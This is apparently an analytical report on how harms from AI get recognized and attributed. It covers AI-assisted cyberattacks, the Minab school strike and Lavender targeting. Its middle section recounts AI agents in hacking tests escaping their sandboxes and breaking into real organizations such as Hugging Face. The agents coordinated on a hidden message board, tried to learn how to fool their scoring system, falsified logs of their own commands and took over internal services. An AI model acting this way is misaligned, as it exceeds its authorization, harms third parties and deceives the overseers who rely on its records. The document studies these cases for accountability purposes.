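These delays are probably shorter than is typical for AI-assisted attacks, since a case that takes three years to explain can't be in the table yet. The table also suggests that recognition depends little on how much harm an attack did. VoidLink became famous although it isn't known to have caused a disaster, while a destructive attack by a careful group could be recorded as one that didn't involve AI. The first AI cyber disaster to be recognized may therefore be the first in which the attacker carelessly left evidence of using AI.

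### If nearly every attack uses AI

After VoidLink, Check Point Research advised analysts to assume that AI had helped to develop any malware they found, even if they saw no sign of it. This is sensible for defenders, because preparing for a faster opponent does little harm if the assumption is wrong, and Check Point's own analysts had just imagined a team that did not exist because they made the opposite assumption.

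The assumption that attackers always use AI may well be correct, but it would be a bad rule for recording AI harms, because AI can be used in an attack without causing the disaster. In the earlier invented example, AI caused three cyber disasters a year, and another thirty were ordinary. If people blamed AI for all thirty-three, they would miss none of the real cases, but 91% of the cases they recorded would be false.

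The term "AI-enabled" also becomes less useful as more attackers use AI. If 98% of attacks involve AI, calling an attack "AI-enabled" is no more informative than saying the attacker used a search engine. Investigators would then learn more by asking whether AI contributed materially to the attack.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to count AI-enabled data breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, using the annual breach reports of Verizon, an American telecoms company that collects cases from police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

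The fall is probably an artefact of how the data were collected. Different organizations contribute data to Verizon each year, and about 70% of the sector's breaches in each year (648 in the first and 892 in the second) were at firms of unrecorded size. If a fifth of those firms were large, the totals for large firms would be about 247 and 228, a fall of 7% instead of 57%. If more than about 27% were large, breaches at large firms would have risen.

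No available source recorded whether AI was involved in a breach, so better data on firm size would still not have answered the question. The researchers counted any use of AI by an attacker as AI-enablement and assumed, from industry assessments, that it was nearly universal in sophisticated attacks on the sector. Under that assumption, counting AI-enabled breaches amounts to counting all breaches. The incident databases did not help either, as the AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second.

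The researchers also wanted to know whether attacks were becoming more likely to succeed, which requires knowing the number of attempts. Attackers don't disclose failed attempts, and firms seem to deal with most of them internally. Among large financial firms, 87% of the recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches, which more likely reflects which incidents firms disclose than how often attackers succeed. The researchers declined to classify the trend. They suggested that government authorities might have enough data to do so, because financial firms report breaches to them directly.

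Verizon's 2026 report includes some evidence from the attackers' side. Anthropic supplied data on 793 actors it had confirmed as breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques, and the most active sought help with 40 to 50. Many of them evidently used Claude for much more than an occasional question.

The figures describe only the attackers Anthropic caught. Anthropic's later, longer analysis covered 832 banned accounts and included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. If Verizon's 793 were chosen in the same way, the median of 15 is probably too high even for banned users, because an account with many requests gives analysts more to assess. The data also don't show whom these users went on to harm, only what they asked for. Connecting an account with a breach would require matching the provider's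 records with the victim's, and usually neither party knows the other's records exist.

### How much difference the AI made

Sceptics accept that attackers use AI but think companies and commentators exaggerate its importance. Dragos wrote in May 2026 that public discussion had sometimes amplified fear and hype about AI compromising infrastructure by itself, which Dragos had not seen in real attacks on industrial systems. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up well-documented techniques. Even Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its successes during the espionage campaign and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

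The companies that disclose these cases also have something to sell. Anthropic argues that the same abilities make Claude useful to attackers and crucial for defence. Gambit published its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and would presumably benefit from more alarm about them, so its caution is more persuasive.

The Mexican evidence answers one of the sceptics' complaints. It shows an attacker working in much the same way as the group Anthropic described, and two companies have examined the files. This makes Anthropic's account of its own case more believable, but doesn't prove it.

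Check Point Research responds to the other complaint, that AI adds nothing new, by agreeing that the techniques are old. But it argues that attackers now work faster and that one person can do what used to take a skilled team. This seems right as far as material contribution is concerned, because an attacker who uses old methods faster can hit targets he would otherwise never have reached.

Some of the supporting numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Claude's 80–90% share of the tactical work does not show what would have happened without it. Check Point Research's digest for January and February presents VoidLink as 30 weeks of normal engineering done in less than a week, but the 30-week figure comes from the AI's own plan, which is poor evidence of how long people would have taken.

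To judge what would have happened without AI, investigators need to know what the attacker could do alone, which depends partly on who the attacker was. If Anthropic is right that a well-resourced state group ran the espionage campaign, that group could probably have broken into some of the same organizations with human staff, though perhaps fewer or more slowly. An amateur might not have broken into any. In Mexico, nobody knows who the attacker was, so investigators can judge his skill only from his conversations and files.

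AI's role may also differ from one victim to the next. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit found that the attacker had compromised several of the Mexican victims manually. AI may have contributed little to those initial break-ins and a great deal to later steps, such as searching the networks and sorting the stolen data. A database that lists the campaign as one incident can't record that difference.

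The clearest sign that AI materially contributed to an attack comes from the water utility near Monterrey. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the utility's office network for him, Claude identified a server that connected to the industrial systems, classified it as an important target and researched ways in. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. If he had succeeded and the water had stopped, the attack would very probably have depended on AI, but investigators would have had little reason to suspect this without the files on his servers.

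## Intrusions by AI systems acting on their own

In 2026, while developers were testing how well their AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the computers of several real organizations that nobody had meant them to attack. Since no person had picked the victims, finding out who was responsible mostly meant finding out whose model it was. The developer's own logs can usually show this, but only if someone thinks to check them.

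### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. People learned at different times that an intrusion had happened, that an AI agent had carried it out, and that the agent ran on OpenAI's models.

Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion, in the week of 13 July. Its security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, and several of those warnings together pointed to a break-in.

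On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public that the intruder was AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent ran from start to finish. The company inferred this from the intruder's behaviour, which included many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived virtual computers. It did not know which model powered the agent, or whether that model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

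An intruder's speed and habits are often weak evidence of AI, so Hugging Face could have been wrong to conclude that an AI was behind the intrusion. OpenAI's admission five days later showed that it was right. But Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to reach that conclusion. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to read it in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which a hospital or a water utility might not have known how to do.

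OpenAI took longer to realize that the agent was its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but at first nobody saw a connection to the breach. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI staff that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

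OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI connected this activity with the breach only by comparing evidence with the victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the call on 20 July would probably have prompted it to search its logs, so it might still have discovered the breach, though later.

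Between 16 and 21 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked a company but not whether criminals, a government or somebody's experiment was behind it. Hugging Face had reasonably treated the attack as a crime. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The uncertainty did little damage here. If the agents had cut off a city's electricity instead, a government might have had to decide how to respond during those five days, when a hostile state would have been an obvious suspect.

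### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble by late May, when one team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

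OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI's responders knew from the start that its agents were involved, but did not see how dangerous the agents' behaviour was. In most domains, by contrast, people see a harm but can't tell whether AI was involved.

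In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, reported that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. He told Reuters that they had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), he and others who reviewed the evidence thought the activity resembled an attempt to find a way in, but they stressed that there was no evidence it had succeeded.

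OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report describes an agent using one user's exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go further. Two outside experts, one at the security company SentinelOne and one at the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, agreed that the activity matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents, so the attribution to OpenAI looks fairly solid. But neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May probing was part of the July breach, so the evidence doesn't support dating the breach to May.

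Wiedermann-Moeller also argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the larger attack. That is possible, but OpenAI let the tests continue after its staff saw other warnings in May and June. One more warning would have helped only if it had reached somebody who understood it and could stop the tests.

### What other developers disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding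 with Irregular, an outside testing company.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third. Later in the same post, Anthropic wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it had little basis for saying this about the third.

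In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public software library, whose automatic scanners detected and removed it after about an hour. One of the victims was a security company. Anthropic did not learn that its model had made the software until it read the transcripts weeks or months later.

Meta's case became public through press reports. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. It promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, but did not make clear whether the victim had noticed the breach first.

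Google took longer to go public. Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected these cases on his blog, notes that Google knew by July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed the hacks only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. That rule is defensible for deciding which events deserve news coverage, but it keeps out of the record near misses that could have warned other developers using the same testing company.

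Outsiders found some of the remaining cases. The Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realized their AI was responsible only after the group had found the evidence. Researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorized edits and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

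The table compares six cases.

| Case | Activity began | AI developer or tester publicly identified | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | July | 21 July | The victim's detection, then matching credentials |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 July | 5 August | The institute's own report |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April | 30 July | A review of old transcripts |
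| Google's three incidents | May | September | A newspaper's enquiry |
| OpenAI's attack on RubyGems | May | September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's activity on Wikimedia sites | May | October | Wikimedia's search of its own sites |

The attack on Hugging Face was the first of these intrusions to be recognized, but at least four of the others began before it. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches the first "publicly confirmed" cases of frontier models autonomously attacking real people and companies. The words "publicly confirmed" matter because Google already knew of its three hacks when the office wrote the letter in August.

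A reader of the OECD's incident monitor would get the order of the intrusions wrong, because its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July, when Anthropic published its findings, rather than April. However, the order depends on how severe a breach must be to count. Hugging Face suffered a much deeper breach than the organizations Claude attacked, so the Hugging Face breach might still come first if the threshold is high enough.

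Much of the activity that became known between July and October had taken place in April and May. Developers, researchers and possible victims had no reason to search for it until July.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour while its own investigation was under way. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

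Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe unusually good access to evidence: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after recognizing that it was outside their task.

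Five weeks after it was publicly known whose models were responsible, the investigators also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer.

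The agents had also researched how to change the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made it look as though they had run a different command from the real one, though only on a small scale. The system under investigation had therefore falsified part of the log, whereas investigators of most AI harms worry that someone will delete the log or never keep one.

Wijk and colleagues described the limits of their investigation in detail. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they reviewed came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The datasets missed a small part of the activity. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which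 often made mistakes.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledged being aware, while drafting, that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their conclusions.

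Their findings are still much stronger evidence than a company's word alone. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and people from outside both companies had read the transcripts. By contrast, outsiders could check little when Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state group in 2025.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and it was one under the definition that depends on people's reactions. Nobody died, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but some leading American AI executives later called for a slowdown, partly because of the threat from out-of-control agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

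The agents' tampering is a good reason to take her doubt seriously. In July, they discussed their plans in writing, often in plain English, and investigators could read both their messages and their reasoning. Agents that were better at altering transcripts, or that coordinated without leaving messages, could do the same damage and leave a much less clear record. But developers now know what to look for, and OpenAI has said it is spending more on monitoring its agents' reasoning. Whether the next case is as easy to recognize will depend largely on whether monitoring improves faster than agents' ability to hide what they do.

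### How many cases remain unknown

The intrusion at Hugging Face was recognized quickly because both companies had kept records and were willing to compare them. If the agents had run on an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, Hugging Face could still have established that an AI had attacked it, but might never have learned whose AI it was.

Most victims may not even notice the breach. Among the three breached organizations for which this is known, only Hugging Face noticed. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't a random sample, but they give no reason to assume that victims will usually raise the alarm.

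Anthropic's review is more useful than most disclosures because it shows how much the company searched. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to AI agents in general, because it comes from hacking tests in which Anthropic had switched off the usual protections against misuse, and it includes only what the reviewers recognized. Customers' agents have stronger safeguards, but they are far more numerous and may have access to real accounts.

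Developers that have not searched for intrusions have none to disclose, so a ranking of companies by admitted intrusions would count against those that searched hardest. Anthropic, for example, would have had none to disclose in July if it had not reviewed its old transcripts.

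## Military targeting and intelligence: harms whose records are secret

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out whose agents were behind a break-in by comparing their records. After an air strike, people on the ground can film the smoke and collect pieces of the missile, but the attacking military holds the records of how it chose the building and normally keeps them secret. The public may learn of a strike within hours and still not know years later whether AI had any part in it.

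### Where AI enters a targeting decision

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir developed. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what Maven does now. It merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It can list possible targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. It also suggests which unit should attack and with which weapons. After the attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

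Human officers are still supposed to approve each strike, but they may check an AI-generated list of targets less carefully than one they compiled themselves. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias.

Anthropic's Claude has been part of Maven since late 2024, but published accounts differ on what it does there. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarizes documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) includes it among the tools that generate and rank targets. A model that only summarizes could contribute to a wrong strike by leaving out a line about a school, while one that ranks targets could put the school at the top of the list.

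Neither mistake would leave a trace at the site, because a cruise missile flies to its coordinates the same way whether a person or a program proposed them.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the local prosecutor's final count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and three others, including an unborn child. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported the deaths of 168 children and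 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

Within little more than a week, outsiders had established who fired the missiles. An American official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. But on 7 March President Trump blamed Iran. The next day, ProPublica reports, the open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

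By 11 March the New York Times had learned of the military's preliminary finding, which Futurism summarizes. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

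Information about AI's part took much longer to emerge. When Futurism asked whether AI had played any role, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it. The military was investigating whether AI models or other software were to blame, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame. Analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

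In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". With most hosted models, the provider can see what its customer does, but here Anthropic couldn't. Amodei also said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web points out that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

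Reports later that month revealed that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. It isn't clear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, before the strike.

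The most detailed account of AI's role came in September, when officials involved in the military's unpublished inquiry spoke to Bloomberg. They described bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

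### Congress and the unpublished inquiry

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask what part AI had played in selecting targets. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person approves every strike, and wasn't looking for it.

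The Senate's equivalent committee applied more pressure with a provision in its June version of the annual defence bill that limited Hegseth's travel funds until he released the inquiry, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports another demand in July.

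As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not published the report. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report, which had been nearly finished for months, until after the congressional elections on 3 November at the earliest. It reportedly concludes that the strike rested on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

The public therefore knows what the inquiry found about AI only from anonymous sources. "Overreliance" is also vague. It could mean that one officer skipped one check, or that a whole headquarters approved whatever the software recommended.

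### Did AI cause the strike?

People supplied the false information that the school was a military site. American databases had listed it as one for years before anyone put Claude into Maven, and Senator Tim Kaine's office complained in a letter to Hegseth that the military kept revalidating it as a target. The claim that AI picked out the school by itself fits this evidence badly.

History supports the opposite claim, that AI made no difference, because militaries made such mistakes long before they had Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases used to check targets lacked the embassy's correct location. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians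 in 2021.

But Albergotti's sources mostly explained where the error came from, not why nobody caught it. Parts of their account were also inferred from normal practice, such as the claim that reviewers "would have" looked over the targets a day or two before the strike. The officials who spoke in September had worked on the inquiry, so they were better placed to know, and they said the site went through Maven. Both groups were anonymous and could have had motives to mislead, since blaming the software protects officers and blaming analysts protects a system on which the Pentagon has a $1.3 billion contract.

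A third explanation is that AI let the military attack so many targets so quickly that a human error was more likely to go unnoticed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Torpey, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1% of candidate targets are really civilian buildings with outdated records. Without AI, staff can prepare 200 targets for the first day, and reviewers catch 30% of these errors. With AI, staff prepare 1,000 targets and reviewers catch only 10% of the errors. The expected number of wrong strikes that day rises from 1.4 to 9. For a civilian building important enough to be on the shorter list, AI raises the chance of being hit from 70% to 90%. But a civilian building listed only because there was room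 for 1,000 targets would not have been hit that day without AI, and with AI it also has a 90% chance of being hit.

It therefore matters whether a shorter list would have included the school. A day's delay might have saved most of the children, because the missiles struck during lessons on the first morning of the war, and the school would probably have closed by the next day.

There are two good objections to this explanation. First, reviewers had missed the error for years when they weren't in a hurry, and more time would not have helped if they had kept looking at the same old images. Second, people chose the pace. The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and the military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, with Central Command's team going from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams checked the Minab site before the launch. The school there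 had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a team of ten might well have found it.

According to the published evidence, a human error put the school in the database, and reliance on AI plausibly made people less likely to catch the error in time. The case that AI contributed materially is strongest if reviewers skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it. Maven could then have contributed without malfunctioning, and Palantir's statement that its software was not at fault could still be true.

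Palantir's actions after the strike support this view to some extent. The company added features that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This suggests that Maven wasn't checking intelligence adequately in February. But Marta Bo of the Asser Institute wrote in March that systems of this kind include functions to flag how recent their data are. If Maven had one, somebody may have failed to set it up properly, which would make the error more the operator's than the software's.

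### What would settle it

Four kinds of record would help to decide between these explanations.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| History of the target database | Whether planners had already chosen the school for the first day before they used Maven |
| Maven's logs | How high the site ranked, whether any warning appeared, and whether Claude summarized documents about it |
| Reviewers' logs and interviews | How long they spent on the site, whether they asked for vetting, and what they expected Maven to check |
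| Results for other targets | Whether reviewers caught fewer outdated records when the list came from Maven |

AI probably made little difference if planners chose the school before Maven ranked any targets and reviewers then studied it for an hour. AI contributed materially if Maven moved the school up from a low priority, or if reviewers approved it within seconds because they trusted the software. The results for other targets matter because a single case can't show whether reviewers generally became less careful.

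Some of these records may not exist. The EU AI Act's logging rules don't cover purely military systems, so they would not have required such logs even from a European army. The inquiry may also have missed some records that do exist. In July CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, according to Crust News, and an official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and that there had been no detailed analysis. But another official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and took time to examine, according to Egypt Independent.

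### Mistakes in both directions

A military's refusal to comment is weak evidence of whether AI was involved, because it would probably refuse in either case. Suppose the Pentagon would stay silent 95% of the time if AI had contributed and 80% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially put the chance of AI involvement at 50% should raise it only to 54% after the Pentagon stays silent.

When people can infer so little from official silence, they fall back on what they already believe. Critics quickly blamed AI for Minab. They had just read that the military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon were quarrelling in public, but neither was evidence about the school. Even the September reports concern Maven in general and don't establish that Claude processed anything about Minab. Blaming Claude in particular could therefore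 be wrong, and neither its critics nor Anthropic can check. Many mistaken strikes in war happen without AI, so blaming AI for even a small share of them could put many false cases on the record.

By late March the opposite conclusion had also spread on thin evidence. Albergotti wrote that the speculation about AI had been wrong. If nobody from the inquiry had later talked to Bloomberg, Minab would probably have been remembered as a purely human error, and any contribution from Maven would have gone unrecognized.

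Most strikes never get this much attention. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April, and Minab accounts for about 7% of them. The military hit more than 13,000 targets in that period. For nearly all the other deaths, the public has no account, even an anonymous one, of what AI did.

Lawyers and human-rights groups also have limited reason to ask whether AI was involved, because they can pursue whoever was responsible without finding out what software they used. The same is true of the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. In June, Amnesty argued that the American military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions at Minab, whether or not it used AI. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there by failing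 to do everything feasible to verify the target. The American government did not consider the report credible.

Secrecy can hide mistakes in intelligence work as well as in targeting. Torpey describes a special-operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the American military nearly boarded the ship. AI's contribution is much clearer here than at Minab because the false claim came from the chatbot. But if the boarding had ended in shooting, the world would have seen a clash between two nuclear powers, and the evidence of what started it might have been one analyst's chat history on a classified network.

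### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known earlier allegation also came from anonymous insiders. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, after sharing them with the Guardian. The officers described a program called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known militants and rated other people in Gaza by how closely they matched. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

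By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

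Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that cross-references sources could also produce ratings. But the army and the officers contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Some evidence supports the officers on this point. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian later reported, a senior Israeli intelligence official described using machine learning to find militants in Gaza in 2021.

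The six witnesses' other claims are harder to check. Six accounts are stronger evidence than one, but all six witnesses spoke to the same journalist, and their units may not have been typical. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. It isn't publicly known how many of them were killed, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, or connected a particular rating with a particular strike.

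Lavender's material contribution is also uncertain. According to the officers, the army allowed strikes on a single low-ranking militant even when it expected them to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People made that rule, and it would have led to many civilian deaths even if the list had contained no errors. Lavender may have increased the toll by supplying far more names than analysts could have found themselves, an argument similar to the one about speed and volume at Minab.

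### Reasons for secrecy and what closed inquiries can do

Militaries have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. A full account of how Maven ranks buildings would help an enemy disguise the important ones. If the software discounts any site with a playground, for example, an army could paint a playground outside its barracks. Detailed records might also expose informants or reveal which databases don't share information. Officers may speak more freely about their mistakes if they know the enemy, the press and prosecutors won't read the transcript.

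These are strong arguments for withholding logs but weak ones for refusing to say whether the military used AI. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly praised the AI tools his forces were using in Iran. The next day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a Palantir conference how commanders could identify a target and attack it using a single program. Iran could therefore learn from the Pentagon itself that Maven was in use. It is also hard to see why a security risk would end with a congressional election. If officials publicize AI's successes and classify its failures, the public will overestimate how well it works.

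The military has published such an inquiry before, releasing a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages within seven months of the 2015 strike on the Afghan hospital. By October, the Minab inquiry had taken longer than that.

A closed inquiry can establish that AI contributed to a harm and get the system fixed, and the checks that Palantir added to Maven may already be preventing other wrong strikes. But if only officials can read the finding, the harm won't be publicly recognized as an AI harm. A military could know of a series of AI disasters that appear in no public chronology, and other armies that buy similar software could repeat the same mistakes.

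The public also has little reason to trust an inquiry that the responsible organization controls. The Minab investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which had carried out the strike. As a compromise, outsiders with security clearance, such as congressional staff, could read the logs and publish only whether AI was used, at which step, and whether it made a material difference. Readers would have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence, whereas METR and Redwood's researchers could quote the reasoning of OpenAI's agents. But readers would know who had examined the evidence, which they don't with an anonymous leak. If Congress required such a finding after every strike that killed more than a set number of civilians, the requirement would also cover strikes that nobody had filmed.

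## Pandemics, fraud and wrongful arrests: harms that look the same with or without AI

An officer with the right clearance could look up what software did in an air strike, even if the records are secret, but people harmed by a pandemic, a fraud or a wrongful arrest often don't know that AI may have been involved. A virus makes people just as ill whether its maker learned the methods from a chatbot or a textbook. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fake broker can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages that won her trust, and a man in a police cell may not know that software picked him out. The evidence of AI use comes from an earlier step that the victim never sees, in a laboratory, a scam office or a police station.

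### What it would take to blame AI for a pandemic

To establish that AI materially contributed to a pandemic, investigators would have to show that the outbreak was unnatural, find out who made the pathogen, and prove that a model gave that person significant help.

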